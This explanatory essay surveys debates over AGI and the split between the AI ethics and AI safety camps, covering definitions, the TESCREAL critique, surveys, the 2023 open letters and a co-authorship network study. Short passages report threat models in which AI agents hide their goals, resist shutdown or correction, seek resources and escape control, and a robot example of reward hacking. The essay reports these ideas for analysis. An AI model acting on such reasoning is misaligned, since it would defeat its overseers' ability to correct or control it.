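The same system can count as AGI under one of these definitions and not under another. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote in 2023 that AGI was already here. Four academics at the University of California San Diego have since taken up the question in *Nature*. Johnson, describing their article, mentions a test in which people judged the language model GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time. Many other researchers think AGI is still some way off, and the disagreement is only partly about what the systems can do. When researchers all say they are working toward AGI, the shared word can hide differences in what they want. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this the "illusion of consensus".

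They describe five further "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse. One is bad science. Researchers who do not specify what they are looking for can count almost any result as progress, and they may call a model's ability to link objects with their context "imagination" without checking whether it resembles human imagination. Another is treating a choice of values as a technical matter. Defining AGI by economic value, for instance, means taking a view on which human abilities matter.

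A field can also adopt a goal because of luck or incentives, as when researchers chase top scores on popular benchmarks that predict little about how a model will work in practice. A developer who calls a system general can put off deciding what it is for, and hence how to test it. This is called "generality debt", by analogy with the "technical debt" that programmers run up when they put off necessary work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also count eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it accepts and its ability to handle new tasks. Few institutions can afford the computing power for AGI research. Those institutions can set the goal, while the people whose lives or professions it would change have little say.

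Most of these problems would remain if everyone stopped saying "AGI", since researchers chase benchmarks in narrow fields too. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim only that the goal of AGI makes the problems worse, and they support this with examples rather than a comparison between AGI research and other AI research. It is also hard to argue that a vague goal prevents engineering progress, given how much the companies pursuing AGI have achieved since. Their question about whether that progress is toward something worth having remains open.

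An obvious reply is to keep the goal and define it better. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI, similar to those for self-driving cars, and suggested linking them to particular risks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take this reply seriously, and admit that they cannot rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps. But they think people embrace AGI largely out of a wish for a single vision for the field. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the field to have many specific goals and to share computing power more evenly among them. They also doubt that any careful definition could now free the term from hype.

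If the field must have a single goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". This seems open to their own first objection, since hardly anyone at OpenAI would reject it and people would interpret "benefiting" in as many ways as they interpret "AGI". In Rawls's terms, it is a concept that leaves the choice of conception open. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would let the people affected decide what it means through democratic deliberation, with researchers and companies accountable to them. On that reading, much of their disagreement with the companies is about who should choose the goal.

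### The "TESCREAL" critique

Gebru and Torres (2024), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, object to the reasons people have for wanting AGI. Émile Torres is a philosopher who once belonged to one of the movements that the paper attacks. "TESCREAL" is an acronym for seven of them, which Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, defines roughly as follows:

- Transhumanism: people should use technology to enhance themselves, for example with much longer lives or new senses.
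- Extropianism: humanity should settle space and create, or become, many kinds of "posthuman" minds.
- Singularitarianism: people will create superhuman intelligence in the medium term.
- Cosmism: nearly the same as extropianism.
- Rationalism: a community, founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to reason and decide better.
- Effective altruism: a community that uses evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.
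- Longtermism: the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the drive for AGI go back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. For example, the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the eugenicists remain widespread among people who want to build AGI. They say the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders escape accountability.

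Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument. The designer of a bridge knows what load it must bear and can test whether it will. A system meant to do anything, anywhere, has no standard operating conditions in which to test it. Gebru and Torres therefore urge researchers to build AI for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety procedures.

The engineering argument against AGI does not depend on who its supporters' intellectual ancestors were. The reply is that engineers can test a general system on a wide sample of tasks and then monitor it in use, though such tests may miss rare and serious failures. The historical argument is a weaker case against AGI, because a goal with discreditable origins may still be good. It does give people a reason to check whether the old prejudices survive in current systems, which requires evidence about those systems.

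Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism are also decades younger than the Dartmouth proposal, so they cannot explain why researchers first wanted intelligent machines. They may help explain why AGI later attracted so much money and talent. The introduction to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, likewise frames the question as how AGI became a dominant goal.

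Brennan's main reply is that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. Torres and Gebru count both Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen as TESCREALists. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research because he expects AGI to kill everyone if people build it with anything like current knowledge, while Andreessen opposes any delay. Brennan accepts that the two share some unusual premises, such as that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. But Brennan compares this to the common ground a medieval peasant would notice between Republicans and Democrats, who both think citizens should choose their leaders by voting. Torres puts more weight on the overlap, and in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* traces AI "boosters" and "doomers" to common origins. Brennan seems right that we can infer little from it about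 what any particular person wants to build. Many effective altruists worry about advanced AI without being transhumanists.

Brennan also thinks the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts. People who believe that AI might cause human extinction within 30 years will worry more about AI, and people who do not will worry more about climate change. Torres, like Yudkowsky, even supports a moratorium on AI research.

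This is a plausible account of their priorities, but Brennan's own essay suggests a deeper disagreement. Many people in the movements that Torres criticizes hope for interstellar colonies and for minds that surpass their creators. Torres has called for slowing or halting technological innovation, for lower birthrates, and for "attunement to nature". If everyone became certain that AGI would be safe, Yudkowsky's main objection to building it would disappear, but Torres would apparently still object. Brennan allows that Torres may have stated these views more strongly than Torres holds them.

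### Capable AI without AGI

Other researchers want many of the benefits expected from AGI but would leave out some of its features. They can make a system narrow, like AlphaFold, or "non-agentic", meaning it pursues no goals of its own and takes no actions in the world. A non-agentic system could still have extensive knowledge of every subject.

Yoshua Bengio proposed a design of this kind in 2025, called "Scientist AI", and founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it. One part of the system would form theories to explain what it observes, and another would use them to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. Scientists could use it to generate and test hypotheses. It could also act as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking it if the risk is too high. Bengio argues that an AI agent with almost any goal has an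 incentive to escape human control, because it will achieve more of its goal if nobody switches it off and if it controls more resources. A system without goals would have no such incentive.

Whether Scientist AI would count as AGI depends on the definition. It would not fit the one in OpenAI's charter, which refers to "highly autonomous systems", but it might one day fit a definition based only on matching people across the full range of intellectual questions. Bengio's plan could therefore be described either as opposing AGI or as trying to build a safe form of it.

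The main objection to Bengio's proposal is that agents are more useful. Customers will often pay more for an AI system that fixes a program than for one that explains how to fix it, so a company that refuses to build agents may lose to one that does. A programmer can also easily turn a question-answering system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and connecting its answers to software that carries them out. Companies have moved quickly toward agents since the proposal. None of this shows that agents are preferable, and a person could share Bengio's aim but conclude that no laboratory can achieve it without rules that bind its competitors.

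### What the AAAI's survey found

The best-known survey on whether researchers want AGI comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society. Its president, Francesca Rossi of IBM, assembled a panel of 24 experienced researchers, who worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 on a report about the future of the field. The report, AAAI (2025), also draws on a survey of 475 people from the society's wider community. Of these respondents, 67% were mainly affiliated with academia and 19% with corporate research. About 20% were students, and 53% were in North America.

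When asked about priorities, 77% of respondents chose designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% chose pursuing AGI directly. Van der Weij, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, took this as a sign of a significant lack of consensus on AGI as the primary goal. That is fair, but it does not follow that 77% reject AGI. Few people oppose an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and a researcher who wanted AGI to be built carefully could have chosen that answer.

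Other answers suggest that many did. TechSpot reports that 70% opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms were in place. But 82% thought AGI should be publicly owned if private organizations developed it, so many of those who wanted the research to continue must have been unhappy about who might control the result. In the 2022 survey of language researchers, 58% called understanding AGI a significant priority. This does not settle the matter either, since people who dread AGI also have reason to want to understand it.

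These percentages are probably based on fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Only about 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. People who chose the AGI questions may have had stronger views about AGI, for or against, than their colleagues. Researchers at the companies trying hardest to build AGI made up a small part of the sample at most.

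In the survey's most widely reported result, some 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* combined this with the finding that over 60% thought human-level reasoning would require systems at least half symbolic. Neither answer shows whether a respondent wanted AGI. As forecasts, both now deserve less weight because AI has improved so much since. TechSpot reported that the best models' performance had plateaued, which soon proved wrong. But the later progress did not come from scale alone, so it does not strictly refute the 76%.

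Rossi's own view resembles Douglas Engelbart's. In Brodsky's *Beyond big models*, an article for IBM, Rossi said that people mean different things by AGI, but that if AGI implies replacing people, AI should "augment human intelligence, not replace it". This position also suits IBM, which sells software for people to use at work. But someone who holds it sincerely would still hold it if they learned that AGI was close.

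### The call to prohibit superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on October 22, 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This is a higher bar than AGI, so a person could sign and still want AI that merely matches people.

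The AI researchers among the prominent signatories came mainly from the safety camp. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Most of the others Hardin names work outside AI research, including the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and several religious leaders. None of them is a leading figure of the AI ethics camp, although Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI, writes about the ethics of technology. The economist Daron Acemoglu also signed, a year after publishing "The AI Safety Debate Is All Wrong". The AAAI's report cites that article for the concern that companies stress extreme outcomes partly to divert attention from harms they are already causing. One can evidently hold that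 view and still want superintelligence prohibited for now.

The signatories do not all want the same future. Bengio wrote of what people must do to "safely advance toward superintelligence", and Russell described the statement as a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence "completely unnecessary", and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called creating it immoral as well as dangerous. If scientists solved the safety problem and the public approved, Bengio and Russell might be willing to go ahead, while Moore might not. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 survey of AI risks, reproduces a question by the researcher Severin Field that separates these positions by letting respondents answer that we should build AGI "eventually, but not soon" or that we should never build it.

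People in both the ethics and safety camps therefore oppose building AGI soon. Gebru, from the ethics camp, wants researchers to work on defined tasks instead, and Yudkowsky, from the safety camp, wants research on advanced AI to stop. Each would consider the other's reasons largely mistaken. The safety camp is also divided over AGI. Amodei has warned for years about catastrophic risks, but his company, Anthropic, builds some of the most capable models on the theory that if powerful AI is coming anyway, cautious developers should be at the front. Amodei shares Yudkowsky's fear of losing control of AI, but Yudkowsky is closer to Gebru on whether to build AGI now.

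Mathematicians have disagreed about their field's goal while largely agreeing about what AI can do. In "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" (September 2026), 25 Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. One of them, Terence Tao, had given a talk that July urging mathematicians to ask what their field's goals and values are, described in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026).

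## How did the AI ethics and AI safety camps form, and how separate are they?

Timnit Gebru and Eliezer Yudkowsky both oppose building AGI soon, but they came to the subject from research traditions that had little contact. Gebru's began with software that was already making decisions about people, while Yudkowsky's began with philosophical arguments about machines that nobody had built. Both traditions had existed for years before a public quarrel in 2023 made them look like opposing sides.

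### From biased algorithms to "Stochastic Parrots"

Much of AI ethics grew out of research on algorithmic fairness. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that US courts used to estimate how likely defendants were to commit another crime. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had labeled Black people high-risk almost twice as often as white people. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Researchers soon proved that a score generally cannot be fair in both senses when the groups reoffend at different rates.

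Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. In each group, the program catches 80% of those who will reoffend and is right about 80% of the people it flags. In the first group it flags 50 people, 10 of them wrongly, which is 20% of those who would not have reoffended. In the second group it flags 20 people, 4 of them wrongly, which is 5%. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more, because the question can't be settled mathematically.

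In "Gender Shades" (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested three companies' programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but one of them misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women. An overall accuracy score had hidden the difference. The study became a model for outside audits of commercial systems.

The other main source of AI ethics was science and technology studies, whose scholars examine how social arrangements shape technology. They taught AI ethicists to study the social conditions around a program as well as the program itself. For example, if a police force has patrolled some neighborhoods more heavily than others, its arrest records will overrepresent those neighborhoods, and a program trained on the records may send officers back to them. Better code would not remove the cause, which is the uneven patrolling.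 A researcher in this tradition is likely to ask who chose to build the system and whether the people it affects had any say.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) applied both ways of thinking to large language models. Gebru wrote it with her Google co-lead Margaret Mitchell, the linguist Emily Bender and Bender's student Angelina McMillan-Major. They argued that ever larger models used a lot of energy and learned from more text than anyone could check, much of it reflecting the views of people who already had power. They also warned that readers would think a model understood what it wrote, when it had only put together likely sequences of words.

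Google's managers asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions for doing so, and in December 2020 the company announced that it had accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later. Their co-authors Bender and McMillan-Major worked at the University of Washington, although a news report, *Ethicists fire back at AI pause letter* (2023), implies that all four lost jobs at Google. Many AI ethicists took the affair as proof that companies would not tolerate criticism of their main products.

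### From philosophy to "Concrete Problems"

The fear that machines might escape human control is nearly as old as computing. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that more capable machines would bring "the dominance of the machine" nearer. Yudkowsky co-founded an institute in 2000 to hasten superhuman AI, then came to think such AI would be extremely dangerous and began working to prevent disaster.

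The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Häggström explains that the argument rests on two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a brilliant machine could care only about making paperclips. The instrumental convergence thesis, which Bengio later used to argue against AI agents, is that almost any goal gives a machine reason to gather resources and stay switched on. Such a machine would also have reason to hide its goals until it was strong enough to resist correction.

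Engineers could not do much with this argument until someone broke it into problems they could study. In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), Dario Amodei and five colleagues, from Google, OpenAI and two universities, described five ways in which an ordinary cleaning robot might go wrong:

- Negative side effects: it knocks over a vase because going through it is quicker.
- Reward hacking: its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it stops looking.
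- Scalable oversight: people cannot check every decision, and it must learn from the few they do check.
- Safe exploration: it experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: it learned to clean offices and behaves dangerously in a factory.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, connect these problems to the older philosophy. Scalable oversight, for example, is a small version of the problem of supervising a superintelligence. But Amodei and colleagues wrote that researchers could discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios, so a reader could take up their agenda without accepting the claims in Bostrom's book. Amodei and colleagues also listed fairness and privacy as neighboring problems that deserved work.

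The people who did accept Bostrom's argument built a community with its own ways of training members and producing knowledge. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors, examines the community's online forums, career advising, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. It describes how an undergraduate might read *Superintelligence* in a student group, choose a career on the community's advice, join a company that builds language models, and spend evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. Donors helped the community grow. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to it through a fund that closed when his company collapsed later that year.

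Ahmed and colleagues argue that the AI safety community fuses its moral convictions with its claims to knowledge, and that outsiders need to understand this to judge those claims. This seems right, but it is not unique to AI safety. Many AI ethicists also chose their subject for moral reasons, and Ahmed and colleagues did not study them for comparison. The safety community is more unusual in how much of its work took place outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that this let its members avoid academia's drawbacks, but that they perhaps also gave up some of its strengths.

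### Safety research outside the safety camp

Many researchers work on safe AI without belonging to this community. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed research on AI safety, most of it peer-reviewed. They searched two databases on November 1, 2023, for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers connected by citations to 11 influential works, then screened nearly 2,800 candidates and kept 383.

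They sorted the papers by the kind of risk they addressed. The largest of the eight groups covered noise and outliers, as when a program misreads a blurred image or learns from wrongly labeled examples. Another large group covered the difficulty of monitoring systems whose workings nobody understands. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", contained the work closest to Bostrom's concerns, including papers on machines that resist correction and a few on existential risk.

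Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is much broader than preventing extinction, and belongs with older work on making aircraft and power stations safe. Their method made this result likely, because "robust" is a common word in statistics and a search for it will find many papers on noisy data. They acknowledge that they also left out the forums where the safety camp does much of its thinking, and most papers that had not passed peer review. Ahmed and colleagues used "AI safety" to mean a social movement, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used it to mean a technical literature. That literature includes work by engineers who make medical classifiers more reliable and may never have heard of the people in the movement.

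### The letters of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, in March 2023. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. It asked whether we should let machines "flood our information channels with propaganda", automate all jobs, or develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace us. By early May it had more than 27,000 signatories, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

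The letter's first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots" as evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" posed profound risks. The paper had argued almost the reverse, that people were wrong to see intelligence in these systems. In a reply that the DAIR Institute (2023) published on March 31, the paper's co-authors accused the letter's organizers of "fearmongering and AI hype" and of following longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology. They wrote that the harms of AI come from the acts of people and companies, and that talk of powerful digital minds hides who is responsible. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They also wanted to give a say to the people most affected, such as migrants under automated surveillance and workers traumatized by filtering a model's output.

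In *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". She thought the letter's priorities would benefit supporters of the institute. The Musk Foundation was one of the institute's major donors.

Gebru and her co-authors overstated some of the charges in their reply. They accused the letter of addressing none of three ongoing harms: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. They were right about the first. But the letter's organizers had written about propaganda and proposed watermarks to identify synthetic media, an idea that Gebru and her co-authors endorsed elsewhere in the reply. The organizers had also objected to leaving decisions to "unelected tech leaders", which Gebru and her co-authors quoted with approval.

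The Future of Life Institute answered some of these criticisms the same day. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote that they were deeply concerned about discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power, and had supported laws against such harms. They also said that they had written the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and others, and that most signatories first saw it when invited to sign. The signatures are therefore a poor guide to who shared the institute's philosophy. Signatories included Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, and Marc Rotenberg, who led a group that campaigned on AI and democratic rights.

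On May 30, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the statement would show them how many experts shared that concern. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. More than 350 people had signed when the statement appeared, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023).

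The company heads' signatures made some critics more suspicious. None of the three had signed the pause letter, which would have required pausing some of their own work. The next day, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan posed a dilemma in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). If the signatories thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centers at once. If not, it was unclear why extinction was as pressing as an ongoing pandemic or a war that threatened to turn nuclear.

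A signatory could reply that a danger some years off may still need work now, because the work takes time. This is a good reply from a professor but a less convincing one from a company head who is building the systems as fast as possible. The company head might believe, however, that rivals would build them anyway.

In June the editors of the journal *Nature* also urged people, in an editorial, to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". They called narratives about existential risk fearmongering and asked for serious discussion of "actual risks". In *Nature and the Machines* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly objected that people can worry about two things at once. Both had led a Cambridge center that studies existential risk, and Price had signed the pause letter.

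Price and Connelly's more interesting objection was about the burden of proof. The worse a possible failure, they argued, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. They estimated that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and suggested this as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. In their view, the editors of *Nature* could not possibly know that the danger was that small. They compared the editors to the NASA officials who overruled engineers' warnings before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986.

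A rule like this needs some limit, because people can imagine endless catastrophes that nobody can rule out. Price and Connelly would limit it to warnings from experts, and many leading AI scientists were giving this one. They concede that the analogy is loose. The *Challenger* engineers had designed the part that failed, while AI scientists were predicting the behavior of systems that did not exist. Their argument is a good reason not to dismiss the risk, but it does not show how large the risk is or how much money should be spent on it.

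### What each camp holds against the other

The tensions predated the letters, but the accusations became familiar after 2023. Many AI ethicists accuse safety researchers of believing the industry's marketing, doubt that language models could become dangerous agents, and say that nobody has explained how a catastrophe would happen. Safety researchers answer that the companies openly intend to build AGI and that no known law of nature prevents it. Events have favored the safety camp on capabilities. Models now do work that almost no one in 2023 expected so soon, which makes the phrase "imaginary 'powerful digital minds'", from the "Stochastic Parrots" reply, harder to defend. This progress does not settle whether people will lose control of such systems.

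Some of the accusations concern character. Bristow and colleagues collected the main ones, including that safety researchers are mostly affluent, highly educated white men who mistake their own outlook for an impartial one. Critics add that the elite worry about extinction because it is the only AI disaster likely to reach them. They also make the "TESCREAL" critique of the movements behind the safety camp and claim that attention to extinction comes at the expense of present harms. A safety researcher can fairly reply that an argument does not become wrong because of who makes it, but a group whose members have similar lives may overlook some problems. Police face recognition, for example, is less likely to harm a typical AI researcher than a Black teenager.

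Warnings about extinction can also benefit AI companies. They can make a company's product sound powerful and therefore valuable, and the company may prefer regulation of hypothetical future systems to regulation of the ones it sells. Safety researchers can point to the pause letter as evidence of sincerity, since it asked companies to give up something they badly wanted. But a company can profit from a sincere warning, so this evidence does not fully answer the charge.

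Ethicists also complain of mistreatment. Some lost jobs for criticizing AI and later watched companies embrace warnings about extinction, and some have heard safety researchers call discrimination a pet issue. Häggström quotes a milder view from Hinton, who thinks that discrimination needs urgent attention but is a less serious threat than digital intelligence replacing humanity. That ranking is hard to avoid for anyone who believes that everyone might die, but someone who has spent years documenting discrimination might understandably still find the comparison hurtful.

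Safety researchers accuse ethicists of dismissing existential risk with ridicule. They object to phrases such as "spicy autocorrect" and to comparisons between their research and a religion. Some compare working only on current algorithms to rearranging the deck chairs on the *Titanic*. Häggström claims that ethicists rarely explain why the risk is negligible, and that the explanations they do give are usually weak. This is unfair to critics such as Narayanan, who has argued in detail that AI will spread slowly and that people can keep control of it. An ethicist could also reply that the burden of proof is on whoever predicts an unprecedented event.

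Another complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the "Scoping Argument", is that ethicists' proposals are too vague to use. An engineer told that a model should promote justice may not know what to change in its training. But many of the ethicists' proposals are meant for people other than engineers. A legislator can require a company to disclose its training data, and an employer can pay content moderators better, without anyone having to define justice mathematically.

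Häggström reported that calls for the other camp to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics side, though he had expected them from both. Safety researchers almost never objected to ethicists' actual work. He signed the pause letter and was relying on informal reading and conversation, but his account fits the texts of 2023. The press release for the extinction statement included a call to address AI's existing harms, whereas the *Nature* editors wanted talk of doomsday to stop. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, the safety researchers Brauner and Chan argued that work on current problems could also help prevent extinction.

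The asymmetry does not show that safety researchers are more generous, because a camp with rich donors and the attention of governments has little reason to ask its critics to withdraw from the debate. It can ignore them, which is one of the ethicists' complaints.

### Was there ever one field to split?

Journalists began to call the quarrel a "schism". Bender rejected the word in a July 2023 post, "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical", arguing that the two groups had never been one. In her account, work on the harms of automated systems drew on long traditions of scholarship, much of it by Black women, while people who feared all-powerful AI had started somewhere else and mostly ignored this scholarship. She also objected that the word made the safety camp look like half of a legitimate field, when she considered its concerns fantasies.

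Bender is right that research on fairness in systems such as court software began separately from the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety, said that until recently he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. He then learned that the two communities "despise each other", like the rival liberation fronts in Monty Python's *Life of Brian*. Those fronts have nearly identical aims, and Bender would deny that the same is true of the two AI camps.

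Her further claim that the safety camp's concerns have no value does not follow from the two camps' separate origins. Two fields can start separately and later discover a common problem, as physicists and biologists did with the structure of DNA. AI ethicists who study transparency and safety researchers who study interpretability both want to know why a model gives the answers it does. Roytburg and Miller see a similar overlap between accountability and scalable oversight, since both require people to supervise systems too complex to check by hand.

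### Who writes papers with whom?

Roytburg and Miller also tried to measure the separation. They gathered 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and security. They searched the papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, which left 11,831. They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts and remove papers mainly about something else, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. The number of these papers published each year grew from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024.

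The researchers labeled each paper by its keywords. About 45% of the papers contained only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms, and 9.5% both, which they labeled "mixed". They also labeled each author based on all of that author's papers. To study collaboration, they kept the 4,564 people with at least two papers and linked any two who had written one together.

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of the ties in this network join two authors in the same group, a measure of homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Of the ties involving a safety author, 73.5% led to another safety author. The corresponding figure for ethics was 68.2%.

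Some homophily would arise by chance, so they compared the network with two null models, which are artificial networks without the pattern being tested. The label-shuffle model keeps every tie in place and assigns the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, which shows what the figures would be if people's fields were unrelated to their positions in the network. The degree-preserving rewiring model keeps each author's number of co-authors but chooses those co-authors at random, which shows how much of a pattern arises only because some people have many more co-authors than others. Random ties between two groups of this size would give a homophily figure of about 50%. After 1,000 runs of each model, the real network's homophily was well above what chance could explain.

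The 83.1% figure is less impressive than it looks. Roytburg and Miller describe these ties as joining authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but 51% of the 4,564 authors were mixed, while 27% worked only on safety and 22% only on ethics.

These figures cannot come from counting only exclusive authors. Anyone who co-writes a safety paper is no longer an exclusive ethics author, so exclusive safety and exclusive ethics authors would never share a tie, and homophily among them would be 100%. The published numbers fit a count with only two groups. For every tie between the groups, 73.5% implies about 2.77 ties within safety (0.735 ÷ 0.265), and 68.2% implies about 2.14 within ethics (0.682 ÷ 0.318). The share of all ties that fall within a group is then (2.77 + 2.14) ÷ (2.77 + 2.14 + 1), or 83.1%. Any mixed authors in that count must have been placed in one group or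 the other, so the headline figure does not show how many people work on both.

The method also builds in some of the homophily it finds. A joint paper creates a tie between two people and also makes their labels more alike. If the only papers two people have written are two they wrote together, their labels will always match. Neither null model removes this effect, because shuffling authors' labels or co-authors also breaks the link between labels and papers. A better test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recompute the authors' labels.

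Roytburg and Miller published another measure that mostly avoids this problem. They linked papers that shared an author and found that 71.2% of the links joined papers of the same kind. About 52% would do so by chance, given how many links each kind of paper has. Researchers therefore tend to stay with one subject, but less than the headline result suggests. More than half of the links from safety papers led to ethics papers, partly because a few prolific people write both.

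All these figures depend on the keywords. "Explainability" was a safety term and "transparency" an ethics term, so two papers on why a bank's software refuses loans could be put in different groups just because they used different words. A paper that matched only one term could not count as mixed. The language model removed many irrelevant papers but did not correct the labels of the rest.

Roytburg and Miller also claim that a few people hold the two fields together. A shortest path is the smallest chain of co-authors that connects two researchers. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the groups, which sounds fragile until one looks at the null models:

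| Share of cross-group shortest paths that pass through | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

With random labels, 86.4% of the paths still run through the top 5% of authors. Well-connected people are on most of the paths between any two groups, so they are not specifically bridges between ethics and safety. Roytburg and Miller emphasize that the top 1%'s share falls to zero once they remove the 100 best-connected authors. It also falls to zero in both null models, because the top 1% is only about 46 people.

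Distances in the network are better evidence of a gap, but the gap is small. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. Ethics authors are slightly less likely to be this closely connected to each other (15.0%) than to safety authors. Pairs of safety authors are connected most often, at 23.6%, perhaps because technical papers tend to have more co-authors. Within seven steps, the difference between cross-group pairs and the average for pairs within a group is no longer statistically significant.

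The remaining evidence shows moderate specialization. Most papers use the vocabulary of one field, and people who have written one kind of paper are more likely to write that kind again. The same is probably true of many neighboring specialties whose members get along well, and Roytburg and Miller did not measure any other pair of fields for comparison. They suggest that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, but co-authorship data alone cannot show why two people have never worked together.

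Roytburg and Miller's groups also don't match the camps closely. Someone who makes a chatbot harder to trick into giving dangerous answers counts as a safety author, even if they have never worried about extinction. Because the study uses conference papers, it leaves out the law reviews and science studies journals where many ethicists publish, and the forums where safety researchers argue. The people who exchanged letters in 2023 were a small and unusually vocal part of both fields. Bender's objection to "schism" also remains untested. A split would show up as ties growing rarer over time, but Roytburg and Miller combined 2020 to 2025 into a single network.

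## What do AI researchers say worries them?

Several teams have asked AI researchers directly what worries them, and two of the results seem to contradict each other. In one survey, only about 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. In another, the median researcher saw a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

### The one thing that worries researchers most

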